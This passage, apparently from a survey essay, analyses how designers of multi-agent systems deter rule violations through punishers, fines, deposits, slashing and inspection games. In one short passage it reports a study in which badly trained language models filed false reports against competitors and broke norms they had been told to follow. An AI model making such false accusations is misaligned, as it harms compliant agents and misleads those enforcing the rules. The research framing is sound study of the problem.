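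A designer short of punishers may not be able to rely on the other agents to punish violators on their own. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models self-interested agents who meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma and see a few of each partner's past actions, while a small minority follow fixed programs. Cooperation collapses if the gain from violating is larger against a cooperator than against another violator, as it is in the warehouse, where the gains are 8 and 5. An agent with a bad record is likely to violate again, so the others prefer to violate against partners with clean records, which makes a good record a disadvantage.

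Heller and Mohlin also find that cooperation can survive in every prisoner's dilemma if agents see only how a partner acted towards those who cooperated with it. A designer could apply the same rule to its violation log by leaving out what agents do to violators. A punisher that keeps its tools from a violator breaks the letter of the norm, but the designer would not log this as a violation.

Punishers also need accurate news of violations. Suppose robots A, B, C and D stand in a row, and each can see and talk to only its neighbours. If C reports that B kept a tool, D cannot check, because everything D hears comes through C. If they stand in a ring, A can also tell D what it saw. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) proves the general version for patient players who see and talk to only their neighbours. Punishment can reliably sustain any outcome that gives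 every player more than its minmax value if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player.

False accusations are a problem with language models. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated environments in which agents could report each other and every report led to removal. Models trained on unrelated bad data, such as harmful medical advice, filed false reports against competitors. In two of the three environments, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the language models that punished the wrong players picked the most conspicuous contributor even before there was any history to react to. These results are a reason to give punishers a simple fixed program.

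### When violators work together or choose whom they meet

Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that violators are "loners" who do not work in teams. A team of violators would gain nothing extra from meetings among its own members, since no pair of robots can earn more than the efficient total of 4. But its members could tell each other which robots are punishers, and violate the norm only when no punisher would find out.

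The threat of punishment can sometimes stop a team from acting together by deterring one of its members. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) gives an example in which Ann, Bella and Carol decide every month which two of them will share a room. Ann and Bella share now, which is worth 2 to Bella. She could get 3 by moving in with Carol, who would also gain. But if she does, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on, and Bella will get only 1 for living alone. If Bella cares enough about later months, she stays with Ann, and Carol cannot move in with her without her consent.

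Ali and Liu show that such schemes fail only against groups whose members have highly aligned interests. In the warehouse, the designer could split two colluding makers by punishing one and favouring the other. Secret payments would undo this by letting the makers share the loss. The method also fails against robots from the same maker, because their interests are identical, so the designer would do better to treat that maker's whole fleet as one violator.

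Violators may also avoid punishers. If a violator skips half its meetings with the 54 punishers, it meets the equivalent of 27 punishers and 46 law-abiding robots, and its expected payoff rises from 1.9 to about 4.5, more than twice the payoff from compliance. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues point out in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* that defectors in a large population may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner, whereas in a small one they risk isolation.

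Harsher punishment gives violators more reason to avoid punishers. In the simulations of *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on the network with punishment and opportunistic partner switching* (2017), defectors facing a large fine preferred even other defectors to punishers as partners. But cooperators could also drop bad partners, and on balance faster partner switching helped cooperators and punishers. A designer can make punishers harder to avoid by making them look like any other robot. It should also measure how common punishers are by the share of meetings that involve one, because a punisher that meets no other robots has no deterrent effect.

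### When agents do not know the policy or do not calculate

A maker that calculates perfectly may still misjudge how many robots are punishers. Suppose it does not trust the designer's announcement and instead watches how 20 robots respond to violators. If 54 percent of all robots are punishers, the maker will see 10 or fewer punishers in its sample about 44 percent of the time. In those cases it will conclude that at most half of all robots are punishers and that violation yields at least 2.5 per meeting.

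*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) analyses this problem for a leader who commits to a strategy that others can observe only a limited number of times. In one example the benefit of commitment disappears, but in another the leader gains from the others' uncertainty. For the warehouse, the simplest precaution is to have clearly more punishers than the minimum. Cooper and colleagues' drivers learned of the punishment by experiencing it after a first violation. This deterred some of them, but 17 of the 31 bullied the car again.

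The last assumption is that agents maximise their expected payoff. Brafman and Tennenholtz also mention agents that decide by worst case or by regret, and these respond differently to the same threat. A single punisher is enough to deter an agent that judges each action by its worst outcome, because violating could then earn −5, while complying earns 2 as long as the others comply.

An agent that minimises its greatest possible regret will violate the norm no matter how many punishers there are. Its regret is 7 if it violates and meets a punisher, and 8 if it complies and meets a law-abiding robot. Complying therefore carries the larger possible regret, and neither figure depends on how likely each meeting is. To deter this agent, the designer would have to make the punishment harsher or the violation less profitable. Agents that learn by trial and error behave differently again, as a later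 section discusses.

Ye and Steinhardt warn that the usual assumptions of rationality do not hold for language models. Their badly trained models violated norms that the instructions explicitly told them to follow, even in settings unrelated to their training. A designer who calculates how many punishers are needed to deter such agents should treat the number as a first estimate and test it.

### When no punishment exists

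Punishment cannot deter some violators, because even the harshest punishment leaves them with at least as much as they would get by complying. For them, the share of punishers required by Corollary 1 is 100 percent or more. In one of Brafman and Tennenholtz's examples, the action the designer wants earns the other agent 3 or −2, depending on what the designer's agent does, while the unwanted action earns it 5 or 6. They call this situation hopeless. A robot that brings its own tools to the warehouse might be similarly hard to deter, because the punishers have nothing it needs.

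The designer can then look for a norm that pays agents more, or reward compliance. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a designer who cannot punish agents or forbid actions, but whose promises of payment the agents trust. They assume only that an agent avoids any action that is never better and sometimes worse than another. They prove that securing a given outcome costs the designer the sum of the most each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate. In the original warehouse game, this comes to 8 + 8 = 16 for every meeting of two uncontrolled robots, four times what the two robots earn from complying. Punishment costs the designer far less in that game if the threat works.

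If the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, however, the designer can bring it about without paying anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of two agents choosing between a fast and a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6, and one alone on the slow server gets 4. If they share a server, each gets half of that server's payoff. The designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does best on the fast server whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does best on the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different servers, so the designer owes neither payment.

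The designer's own agents can also improve a system without punishing anyone. *Hypernetwork-Based Approach for Optimal Composition Design in Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the 1996 distinction between controllable and uncontrolled agents to New York taxi data. In the simulation, a platform pays some drivers to follow its instructions, which discourage them from crowding into areas that already have too many taxis. The other drivers keep seeking fares for themselves. With 100 taxis, increasing the share of controlled drivers raised the number of passengers served by 16 percent. With 60 taxis, the increase was about 5 percent, because there were plenty of passengers for everyone. With 200, controlling more drivers made no noticeable difference, because even selfish drivers could serve most of the demand.

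## Setting the size of the sanction

Punishers can only lower what a violator earns in later meetings. A designer that can take something directly from the violator has more control because it can choose how much to take. Suppose the warehouse designer admits a robot only after its maker leaves a deposit, and inspects some robots as they leave. If an inspector finds a warehouse tool on a robot, the designer keeps some or all of the deposit.

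Let g be what the maker gains from one violation compared with complying, p the detection probability and S the sanction, with g and S in the same units of money. Often the maker keeps the gain even if an inspector catches the robot, because the robot has already saved the time. A violation then brings in g and costs pS on average, so complying is better if

S > g/p.

In other cases detection cancels the gain, for instance because the designer refuses to pay for the job that the robot rushed. The maker then gets g only with probability 1 − p, so a violation is worth (1 − p)g − pS, and complying is better if

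S > g(1 − p)/p.

With g = 10 and p = 0.2, the sanction must exceed 50 in the first case and 40 in the second. The two thresholds always differ by exactly g. Cancelling the gain therefore makes a large difference when detection is likely and hardly any when it is rare:

| Detection probability | Violator keeps the gain of 10 | Detection cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | more than 12.5 | more than 2.5 |
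| 0.5 | more than 20 | more than 10 |
| 0.2 | more than 50 | more than 40 |
| 0.01 | more than 1,000 | more than 990 |

Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives both conditions for supply chains. In the proposed system, companies put up a stake and publish signed records of their goods' location, quantity and storage conditions. If two of a company's records contradict each other, anyone can publish the pair as proof, and the company loses its stake. By then a counterfeit part may already be in a machine and the payment cleared, so Cochinescu recommends designing for the case where the violator keeps the gain.

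The p in these formulas is the probability of a sanction, which can be much lower than the probability that somebody notices the violation. Cochinescu's system takes a stake only if the records alone show who is at fault. If a carrier's record contradicts a supplier's, either could be wrong, and people outside the system have to decide who is at fault. In a test on synthetic records, the software assigned blame in 59 cases and left 11 open. A supplier whose false records are all consistent never triggers a sanction, so p is zero and no stake can deter it.

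The designer also has to estimate g, the gain from a violation. Cochinescu bases the estimate on the largest transaction a company can report, and sets the stake at a multiple of it, such as 1.5, plus a surcharge for a bad history. If a lie gains the company the full value of the transaction, a stake of 1.5 times that value deters it only if p, the probability of detection, is above two thirds, or above two fifths if detection cancels the gain. A lie that also wins future business is worth more than the transaction, so deterring it requires a larger stake.

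The designer can instead base the fine on the harm, which is often easier to measure than another maker's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, survey the economics of enforcement and show that a fine of h/p makes a violator pay for the harm h on average. If a missing tool costs the other robots 14 and p is 0.2, the fine is 70. A maker that would gain 10 from taking the tool complies, while one that would gain 30 in an emergency takes it and risks the fine. This suits a rule that the designer would sometimes want agents to break. If collecting a fine costs the designer 5, Polinsky and Shavell would add that amount, making the fine 75.

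### Allowing for false positives

An inspector may mistake a robot's own drill for one of the warehouse's. Let q be the probability that a compliant robot's maker loses S in this way. Complying then costs qS on average, and in the kept-gain case the condition becomes

(p − q)S > g.

With g = 10, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the sanction must exceed 25 instead of 20, and an honest maker loses 2.5 per visit on average. Polinsky and Shavell obtain the same result for courts, where convicting the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does. It reduces the advantage of obeying the law, and no fine deters anyone if q is as high as p.

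An honest maker's expected loss from mistaken sanctions rises quickly with the error rate q. At the smallest sanction that deters violations, this loss is qg/(p − q) per visit. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the sanction must exceed 50 and the expected loss is 15, which is more than a violation would gain. Honest makers will then stay away from the warehouse unless access is worth more than 15 per visit.

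False positives can also drive out the wrong agents. Suppose access is worth 2 per visit and the designer charges a fine of 25, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 as before. An honest maker can expect 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and leaves. A maker with more to gain from a violation, say 12, can expect 2 + 12 − 12.5 = 1.5 and stays. Polinsky and Shavell mention subsidising participation as a remedy. If the designer pays every visitor 2.5 whatever its robot does, honest makers no longer lose on average, and violating is no more attractive than before. On average, the fines that honest makers pay by mistake would exactly cover their own subsidies. But the subsidy would have to go to makers rather than accounts, or one maker could collect it under many names.

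Agents may also change their behaviour to avoid a false accusation. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take excessive precautions to reduce the chance of being mistakenly found at fault. A maker might program its robot to stay away from the tool shelves even when it needs a tool and would have returned it. The designer therefore has a reason to measure q before raising S, especially if it bases penalties on noisy complaints, as in an experiment discussed later.

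### Rare inspections and large fines

In the kept-gain case, a violator that maximises its expected payoff responds only to the product pS. The designer can inspect half the robots and fine violators slightly more than 20, or inspect one in a hundred and fine them slightly more than 1,000. Both policies deter equally well, but the second requires only a fiftieth of the inspections. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average punishment, society does best to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the punishment to match. He thought the savings helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders severely but caught few of them.

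Becker set no upper limit on the fine. Polinsky and Shavell explain that later economists pointed out that his argument implies taking everything the offender owns, and add that even then, society should tolerate some violations. If the expected fine equals the harm, people who are just barely deterred would gain about as much from a violation as others would lose. Slightly fewer inspections would save money and allow these violations at almost no net loss.

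But a violator may not have 1,000 to lose. If the designer can take at most W, the detection probability has to exceed g/W. With a deposit of 50, the designer must catch more than one violation in five. Wealth also differs between agents. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that the best fine is then generally below the wealth of the richest, and may be below that of most people. One reason is that inspections must be frequent enough to deter those who can pay little, and at that frequency a moderate fine also deters the rich.

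A sanction's effect also depends on the maker's attitude to risk. Suppose a maker minds losing 1,000 only ten times as much as losing 20, though it is fifty times as much money. Inspecting half of the robots with a fine of 20 costs this maker the equivalent of 10 on average, while inspecting one in a hundred with a fine of 1,000 costs it the equivalent of only 0.01 × 200 = 2, so the rare inspections would no longer deter it. Becker knew of this problem and cited American data on seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the length of the sentence, which in his theory means that the offenders like risk.

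Makers that dislike risk are easy to deter, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that the risk of a rare, ruinous fine harms whoever bears it, and false positives impose that risk on honest agents too. If the designer in the earlier example inspects a tenth as often, p falls to 0.05 and q to 0.01, and the fine has to exceed 250. Honest makers still lose 2.5 per visit on average, but now one honest visit in a hundred costs 250, which could bankrupt a small maker. Polinsky and Shavell argue that sparing law-abiding people this risk can justify a much lower fine, since they usually far outnumber those who break the law. If the false positives come from another source, such as complaints, fewer inspections lower p but not q, so the fine has to rise further.

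A very large fine can also reduce p. Becker conceded that juries may refuse to convict if they find the punishment excessive, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may work harder to avoid detection. A warehouse inspector might choose not to report a drill if the maker would be fined 1,000, and the maker would have more reason to pay for a compartment to hide it.

The designer can save on inspections in a less extreme way by offering a lower fine to makers that report their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection, so an offender pays $100 on average. If the fine for self-reporting is $99, offenders will report themselves, and breaking the rule costs almost as much as before. A warehouse designer would also learn sooner which tools are missing.

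### Small and large violations

If every violation costs the whole deposit, a robot that has decided to break a rule has no reason to stop at a minor violation. Suppose a robot can break a rule by keeping a tool for an hour or for a whole day, and the designer detects half of the violations of either kind. Most robots would gain 10 from the hour and 16 from the day. They comply, because a fine of 50 for either violation would cost them 25 on average. But a robot with an urgent order would gain 30 from the hour and 36 from the day, so it breaks the rule anyway, and it keeps the tool all day because the fine is the same.

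If the designer lowers the fine for an hour to 30, this maker can expect a net gain of 30 − 15 = 15 from the hour and 36 − 25 = 11 from the day, so it returns the tool after an hour. The other makers still comply, since their gain of 10 is less than the expected fine of 15. Economists use the term *marginal deterrence* for discouraging the more harmful of two violations by punishing it more heavily. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper, who needs a reason not to kill the victim as well.

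The two aims can conflict. If most makers gained 20 from the hour and 24 from the day, the fine for an hour would have to exceed 40 to deter them, but any fine above 38 would again give the urgent maker a reason to keep the tool all day. Polinsky and Shavell find that it can be worth accepting more small violations to prevent some large ones. The designer could instead inspect more often for large violations, but not separately if a single inspection reveals both kinds. It then has to inspect often enough to deter the worst violation, whose fine is already at the maximum. Lesser violations face the same inspections, so their fines can stay well below the maximum. This also weakens Becker's case for rare inspections, since the designer cannot inspect less for the minor rule without also inspecting less for the serious one.

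### When violations outnumber inspections

So far p has been constant, but a designer with a fixed budget can handle only a limited number of cases. If its inspectors can process 20 violations a day, p is 0.5 when there are 40 violations a day and 0.1 when there are 200. The fine needed to offset a gain of 10 then rises from 20 to 100, so a fine of 50 deters violations when they are rare but not when they are common.

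*An Agent-Based Simulation on the Market for Offenses* (Winoto, 2002) simulated this effect using a model by the economist Fender. Of 2,000 agents, half never commit crimes. In each period, the others choose between honest work, which pays between 1,000 and 3,000, and a crime that pays 2,000 if it succeeds and 500 if it fails. The government can afford to punish 100 offenders. If no more than 100 agents offend, punishment is certain and they would do better working honestly. If all 1,000 potential offenders commit crimes, each faces only a 10 percent risk of punishment and can expect 1,850. An honest agent would lose about 2,100 to crime and taxes, so even a potential offender who could earn 3,000 from honest work does better by offending.

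When all potential offenders knew the actual risk and the initial punishment rate was 60.3 percent, the society could end up with either a low or a high crime rate under the same penalties. When nine in ten potential offenders instead guessed the risk at random within a narrow range, crime settled at an intermediate level unless the initial punishment rate was above 74 percent or below 43 percent. A designer should probably inspect heavily when a system opens, because restoring compliance later would require a much larger budget.

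*Controlling malevolent behavior in open multi-agent systems by means of deterrence theory* (Winoto, 2003) discusses several preventive schemes for open systems, where agents with different owners can come and go, and uses simulations to compare the strengths and weaknesses of different policies. In *A Study of Malicious Agents in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Winoto and Tang (2008) accept that people will sometimes have to intervene, but expect automatic mechanisms such as reputation to work better in the long run.

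### What the designer can take

A sanction can only be as large as what the violator has to lose. In the warehouse, this is the deposit plus what the maker would have earned from future visits. If a maker expects to earn 2 from each of 15 more visits, exclusion costs it 30. A deposit of 25 brings the total to 55, enough to offset a gain of 10 at p = 0.2. On the last visit only the deposit is left, and that deters a violation only if p is above 0.4. The designer should therefore choose a deposit large enough to deter violations on its own, and return it only after the final inspection.

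The deposit also has to cover everything an agent can gain before the designer catches it. If a robot can gain 60 by collecting six tools before an inspection, a deposit of 50 would not deter it even if detection were certain. Cochinescu's stake has a similar weakness, since it depends on the value of a company's largest single transaction, but a company might report many false transactions before anyone finds a contradiction.

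Software agents usually own nothing, so the sanction has to fall on their owners. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion about employees who cannot pay a fine. If the fine falls only on the employee, the employee and the firm together pay less than the full amount, so the firm should pay at least the part that the employee cannot.

Honest makers get their deposits back but cannot use the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a deposit of 50 costs 5 a year. Small companies may be unable to raise the deposit. Cochinescu suggests that they pool their deposits and share the risk of losing them. This could weaken deterrence considerably. If ten companies share a deposit of 50 equally, a violator bears only 5 of the loss, unless the others can make it repay them.

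A designer that can impose only small sanctions may do better to punish dangerous acts before they cause harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If detection is certain in both cases, a fine imposed only after a spill has to be $10 million, but a fine for using the tank need only be $1 million. The warehouse designer could likewise charge a robot a small fine for leaving a tool in the aisle, instead of a large fine after another robot crashes into the tool. But the designer would then have to detect misplaced tools, which are easier to miss than a crash.

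### Starting again under a new name

If an excluded violator can return under a new name, it loses at most what it takes to get the new name plus any disadvantage of being a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem in a model where randomly matched players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but names are free, and players occasionally make mistakes.

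Players can sustain cooperation by treating newcomers badly. Established players exploit each newcomer for a round, so a violator that takes a new name is exploited again. Similarly, eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and online traders of cards for the game Magic expected a newcomer to send theirs first. Genuine newcomers receive this treatment too, although they have done nothing wrong. Players could spare them by punishing everybody after any violation, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

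Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better than making newcomers pay dues, if the population is large and mistakes are rare. If a share α of the players is replaced each round, the average payoff per round is at most about 1 − α/(2 − α). Replacing a tenth of the players each round lowers this limit to about 0.95, compared with 1 when nobody leaves. The loss grows with turnover, which can be high among software agents because many exist only for a single task.

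An entry fee can replace the dues, but it affects rich and poor players differently. In an example from the paper, players stay for ten rounds on average, and rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A rich player gains 1 by exploiting a cooperator and then buying a new name, so the fee must be above 100 to prevent this. A poor player expects to earn only about 10 during its stay, so it would never pay such a fee.

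A deposit is better for honest agents, because they get it back. Friedman and Resnick object that a central authority has to decide who forfeits it, and many internet users distrust such authorities. In a system with a designer, that authority already exists. Every new name requires a new deposit, so a violator that changes its name still loses a deposit for each violation the designer detects. But the designer cannot raise the penalty for repeat offenders if it does not recognise them.

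Friedman and Resnick propose a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary gives each person a single certified name for a community, and members treat anyone without one as untrustworthy. The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter inside, which contains the name. A designer could use such certificates to tie agents to their owners without revealing who the owners are, provided it can first establish that two applicants are different people or companies.

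### Violations by several agents

If k agents commit a violation together and share a single gain equally, each has less to gain, so Cochinescu divides the minimum stake in both conditions by k. Each agent's stake must exceed g/(kp) if they keep the gain, or g(1 − p)/(kp) if detection cancels it. For two agents with a shared gain of 10 and p = 0.2, these minimums are 25 and 20, compared with 50 and 40 for a single agent. An unequal split would not help them. If each loses more than 25 on detection, their expected losses add up to more than 10, so at least one of them would be better off refusing.

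The reduction applies only if the agents share one gain and the designer can sanction all of them. If each firm in a price-fixing agreement gains 10, each needs the full stake of 50. Each agent also needs the full stake if one breaks the rule for both and secretly pays the other, because the designer will then sanction only one of them.

Partners can also protect each other by declining to report each other or by coordinating their records so that no contradiction appears. Cochinescu considers this the more dangerous kind of collusion. If it lowers p from 0.2 to 0.05, each of the two agents needs a stake of more than 10/(2 × 0.05) = 100, twice as much as a violator acting alone. In general, shielding raises the required stake more than sharing the gain lowers it once p falls by more than a factor of k. A designer that relies on agents to report each other should therefore calculate the stake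 from the detection probability that would remain if the partners kept quiet.

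## Making the threat credible

A large deposit does not deter a maker that expects to get it back whatever its robot does. By the time the designer discovers a violation, the harm is done, and punishing the maker may only add to it.

A threat's credibility is in doubt only in games where punishing also harms the punisher, as when a self-driving car blocks a bridge that it needs to cross itself. This problem does not arise in the warehouse game or any other prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is already the best reply to a defector.

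Suppose punishing a maker means closing an aisle to search its robot, which lowers the designer's payoff by 3 and recovers nothing. The maker moves first, and the designer then decides whether to punish.

| | Maker's payoff | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker complies** | 0 | 0 |
| **Maker violates, designer lets it pass** | 10 | −5 |
| **Maker violates, designer punishes** | −10 | −8 |

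After a violation, the designer loses 5 by doing nothing and 8 by punishing, so it does nothing. The maker foresees this, ignores the threat and takes the 10.

The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the maker complies because it expects punishment. Planning to punish does not lower the designer's payoff there, because the designer never has to do it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, find the same two equilibria in a game between a monopolist and a firm that might enter its market. They reject the one that rests on the threat, because the monopolist would not want to fight once the other firm had entered. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring *subgame perfection*, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, according to Econlib. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's strategy remains a best reply from every point in the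 game onward, including points that the players never reach.

### Punishing to protect later rounds

If makers keep coming back and nobody knows when the last visit will be, letting a violation pass can be expensive. Suppose that makers comply as long as the designer has punished every violation, but violate on every visit once it has let one pass. Each of those later violations costs the designer 5. Let δ be the *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is lower if the designer is impatient or if the warehouse may close before then. Leniency costs 5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ and so on, which adds up to 5δ/(1 − δ). Punishing costs 3 now, so it pays if

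5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 3/8.

A designer with a discount factor of 0.9 would lose 45 through leniency, so its threat to spend 3 is easy to believe.

However, repetition makes the threat credible only if makers draw conclusions from what the designer does and already expect it to act on the threat. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that a monopolist facing an endless series of challengers can make a credible threat, but that the game has many other equilibria. In the warehouse, for example, makers might violate the norm on every visit, whatever the designer has done before. Punishing them would then change nothing, so the designer would be right not to do it.

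### When everyone knows the last round

A known closing date seems to destroy the threat. Selten showed this in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in many towns and faces a potential competitor in each, one town at a time. The chain could start a ruinous price war against the first competitor to scare off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts explain why this strategy fails, and their argument also applies to a warehouse that will close after twenty visits.

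On the twentieth and last visit, the designer has no later violations to deter, so it would let a violation pass, and the maker violates. Punishing a violation on the nineteenth visit can't change what happens on the twentieth, so the designer would let that one pass too, and the nineteenth maker also violates. The same reasoning applies to every earlier visit, back to the first. Even if the designer had punished every violation so far, the next maker would still expect leniency. Selten himself thought sensible people would not behave like this, and economists call the result the *chain-store paradox*.

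In 1981, Rosenthal argued that players should assign their own probabilities to every later move instead of assuming that everyone will follow the equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption of *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody knows that punishing does not pay, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The argument can fail if makers are even slightly unsure.

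Kreps and Wilson calculate how slight a doubt about the designer can make its threat credible. Suppose makers think the designer might always punish, perhaps because its robots are hardwired to do so. An ordinary designer can then gain by imitating a hardwired one, since a single lenient act would reveal that it is not hardwired. With the payoffs in the table, a maker gains 10 if the designer is lenient and loses 10 if it punishes, so the maker complies if punishment is more likely than leniency. On the last visit an ordinary designer never punishes, so the maker complies only if it thinks the probability that the designer is hardwired is above 1/2.

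One visit earlier, a probability above 1/4 that the designer is tough is enough to deter the maker. If makers put that probability at 0.3, an ordinary designer punishes just often enough to bring the overall probability of punishment to 0.6. Makers who see a punishment then raise their estimate to 0.3/0.6 = 1/2, which leaves the last maker undecided. Each additional visit halves the required probability, so with ten visits to go it is 1/1,024. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent firm is tough deters every challenger until about the last ten rounds.

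The designer still has to care enough about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary monopolist gives in at the first challenge if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), where a is the benefit of deterring one challenger divided by the cost of fighting one. In the warehouse a is 5/3, so the threshold is again 3/8.

Milgrom and Roberts mention early twentieth-century government studies that found shipping companies using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, though they admit it is hard to tell whether the companies did this to deter others. A designer's reputation for carrying out threats loses its value as the system nears its end. The designer should therefore either avoid announcing a closing date that leaves makers with nothing to fear, or hold deposits that makers automatically forfeit for violations.

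### Letting a program carry out the threat

A designer can also give up its freedom to be lenient, as Brafman and Tennenholtz propose with their hardwired punishers. In the game above, a designer that commits to punishing gets 0, because the maker complies, while one that remains free to be lenient gets −5.

Game theorists call a player that commits first a *Stackelberg leader*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) recalls his argument that a firm with one rival gains by committing to how much it will produce. The paper studies leaders who can also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it could get in a Nash equilibrium without commitment.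 This requires that the leader can choose its commitment freely and that the other player knows what the leader has committed to.

Publishing the punishers' code helps makers understand the threat, but they also need to know that the robots run this code and that the designer cannot change it later. If the designer can update the robots overnight, publishing the code does little to commit it to the punishment. An outside auditor could check the robots, or the designer could let a system it does not control impose the penalty.

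One such system is the *smart contract*, a program that runs automatically when its conditions are met. It is stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. A smart contract can hold a deposit and take some or all of it after a failed audit, a penalty known as *slashing*. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, points out that the penalty need not be in anybody's interest when it falls due, because the contract imposes it automatically. Qazi concludes that this removes the credibility problem entirely, but assumes that the designer fixes the rules in advance and never changes them. If somebody can amend or suspend the contract, the threat's credibility depends on that person's resolve to let the penalty stand.

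### Slashing and the deterrence ratio

Qazi studies networks in which independent providers supply storage, wireless coverage or computing power for rewards. Providers can violate the rules in many ways, but the contract receives only the pass or fail result of an audit. For each profitable violation, Qazi divides the provider's gain by the *detection gap*, the amount by which the violation raises the probability of failing. The *deterrence ratio* Γ is the highest result across all such violations and all conditions a provider may face.

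With one kind of violation, this restates the earlier condition (p − q)S > g. With several, the most profitable violation may not be the hardest to deter. Suppose honest providers fail 10 percent of audits. A provider that switches its machine off gains 10 and fails 50 percent, so deterring it requires a potential loss of 10/0.4 = 25. A provider that skips maintenance gains only 4 but fails 20 percent, so deterring it requires 4/0.1 = 40. To deter both, the contract must make providers stand to lose at least 40. As with fines, no deposit or reward based only on passing and failing can deter a violation that does not make failure more likely.

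The contract can also move a provider that fails an audit to probation, where it earns less. If S is the amount slashed, Φ the smallest loss in later rewards that a failure can cause, and δ the provider's discount factor, compliance is a best reply after every history exactly when

S + δΦ ≥ Γ,

provided that honest providers find it worthwhile to stay and cannot escape probation under a new name. In a single encounter there are no later rewards, so the deposit has to cover all of Γ.

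In Qazi's numerical example, Γ is 20, the largest possible deposit is 10 and δ is 0.95. Probation therefore has to cost the provider 10/0.95, or about 10.5. To stay in the network, a provider on probation must still earn 13.5 per round, made up of 10 for the cost of the service, 2 for what it could earn elsewhere, 1 for the money tied up in the deposit and 0.5 for slashing by mistake. A provider in good standing must earn about 10.5 more, or 24. The network would save money by asking for a larger deposit and paying smaller rewards, but the deposit is already at its maximum.

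Lengthening the probation can weaken this threat. If a provider must pass three audits before its pay rises, passing the first brings it only one step closer, so it has less reason to comply. In the example, the difference in pay would have to increase from 10.5 to about 12.9 to make up for this. Qazi finds that a single step of probation is best, unless the network has other reasons for a longer probation.

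Qazi assumes that providers top up their deposits after each penalty. If they do not, a contract that always takes the same share of the deposit becomes less threatening with each penalty. At 20 percent, a provider with a deposit of 100 loses 20 the first time but only 16 the second. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) proposes raising the share as a provider's record becomes more suspicious. Newcomers have to start under some suspicion, or violators could escape a bad record by registering again. But the more suspicion newcomers start under, the more an honest one may lose to mistaken penalties in its first rounds.

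The deposits can be very large. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for economies of AI agents, calculates a refundable deposit of $376,259 for each high-risk task, which only agents with cheap access to capital could afford. One variant lowers the deposit to about $324,000, but an agent would still lose around $89 a day in returns on that money.

Automatic penalties are already in use. The storage network Filecoin slashes deposits when providers fail to prove they are storing data, and members of the wireless network Helium verify each other's coverage. Qazi reports that both networks have still suffered substantial attacks, in which providers faked their locations or bought their own services to collect rewards. Enforcement may be hardest in networks that sell the output of AI models. As cheaper substitutes become harder to tell from the real model, the detection gap approaches zero and Γ grows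 without limit.

### Committing to an inspection rate

A warehouse designer that sends out inspectors can also be tempted to save money on inspections. Suppose a maker gains 10 from a violation, an inspection always reveals the violation, and the sanction is 40. An inspection costs the designer 2. The designer loses 30 from a violation but gains 20 by catching the violator, for instance because it recovers the tool. The designer's payoff comes first in each cell.

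| | Maker complies | Maker violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer inspects** | −2, 0 | −12, −30 |
| **Designer does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |

If makers always comply, inspections are wasted, so the designer stops them. Makers then start violating, the designer resumes inspections, and makers comply again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that this *inspection game* has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. Here the designer inspects 25 percent of visits, so the expected sanction, 0.25 × 40 = 10, equals the gain from violating. Makers violate on 10 percent of visits, because at that rate the expected benefit of an inspection, 0.1 × 20 = 2, equals its cost. The designer loses an average of 3 per visit.

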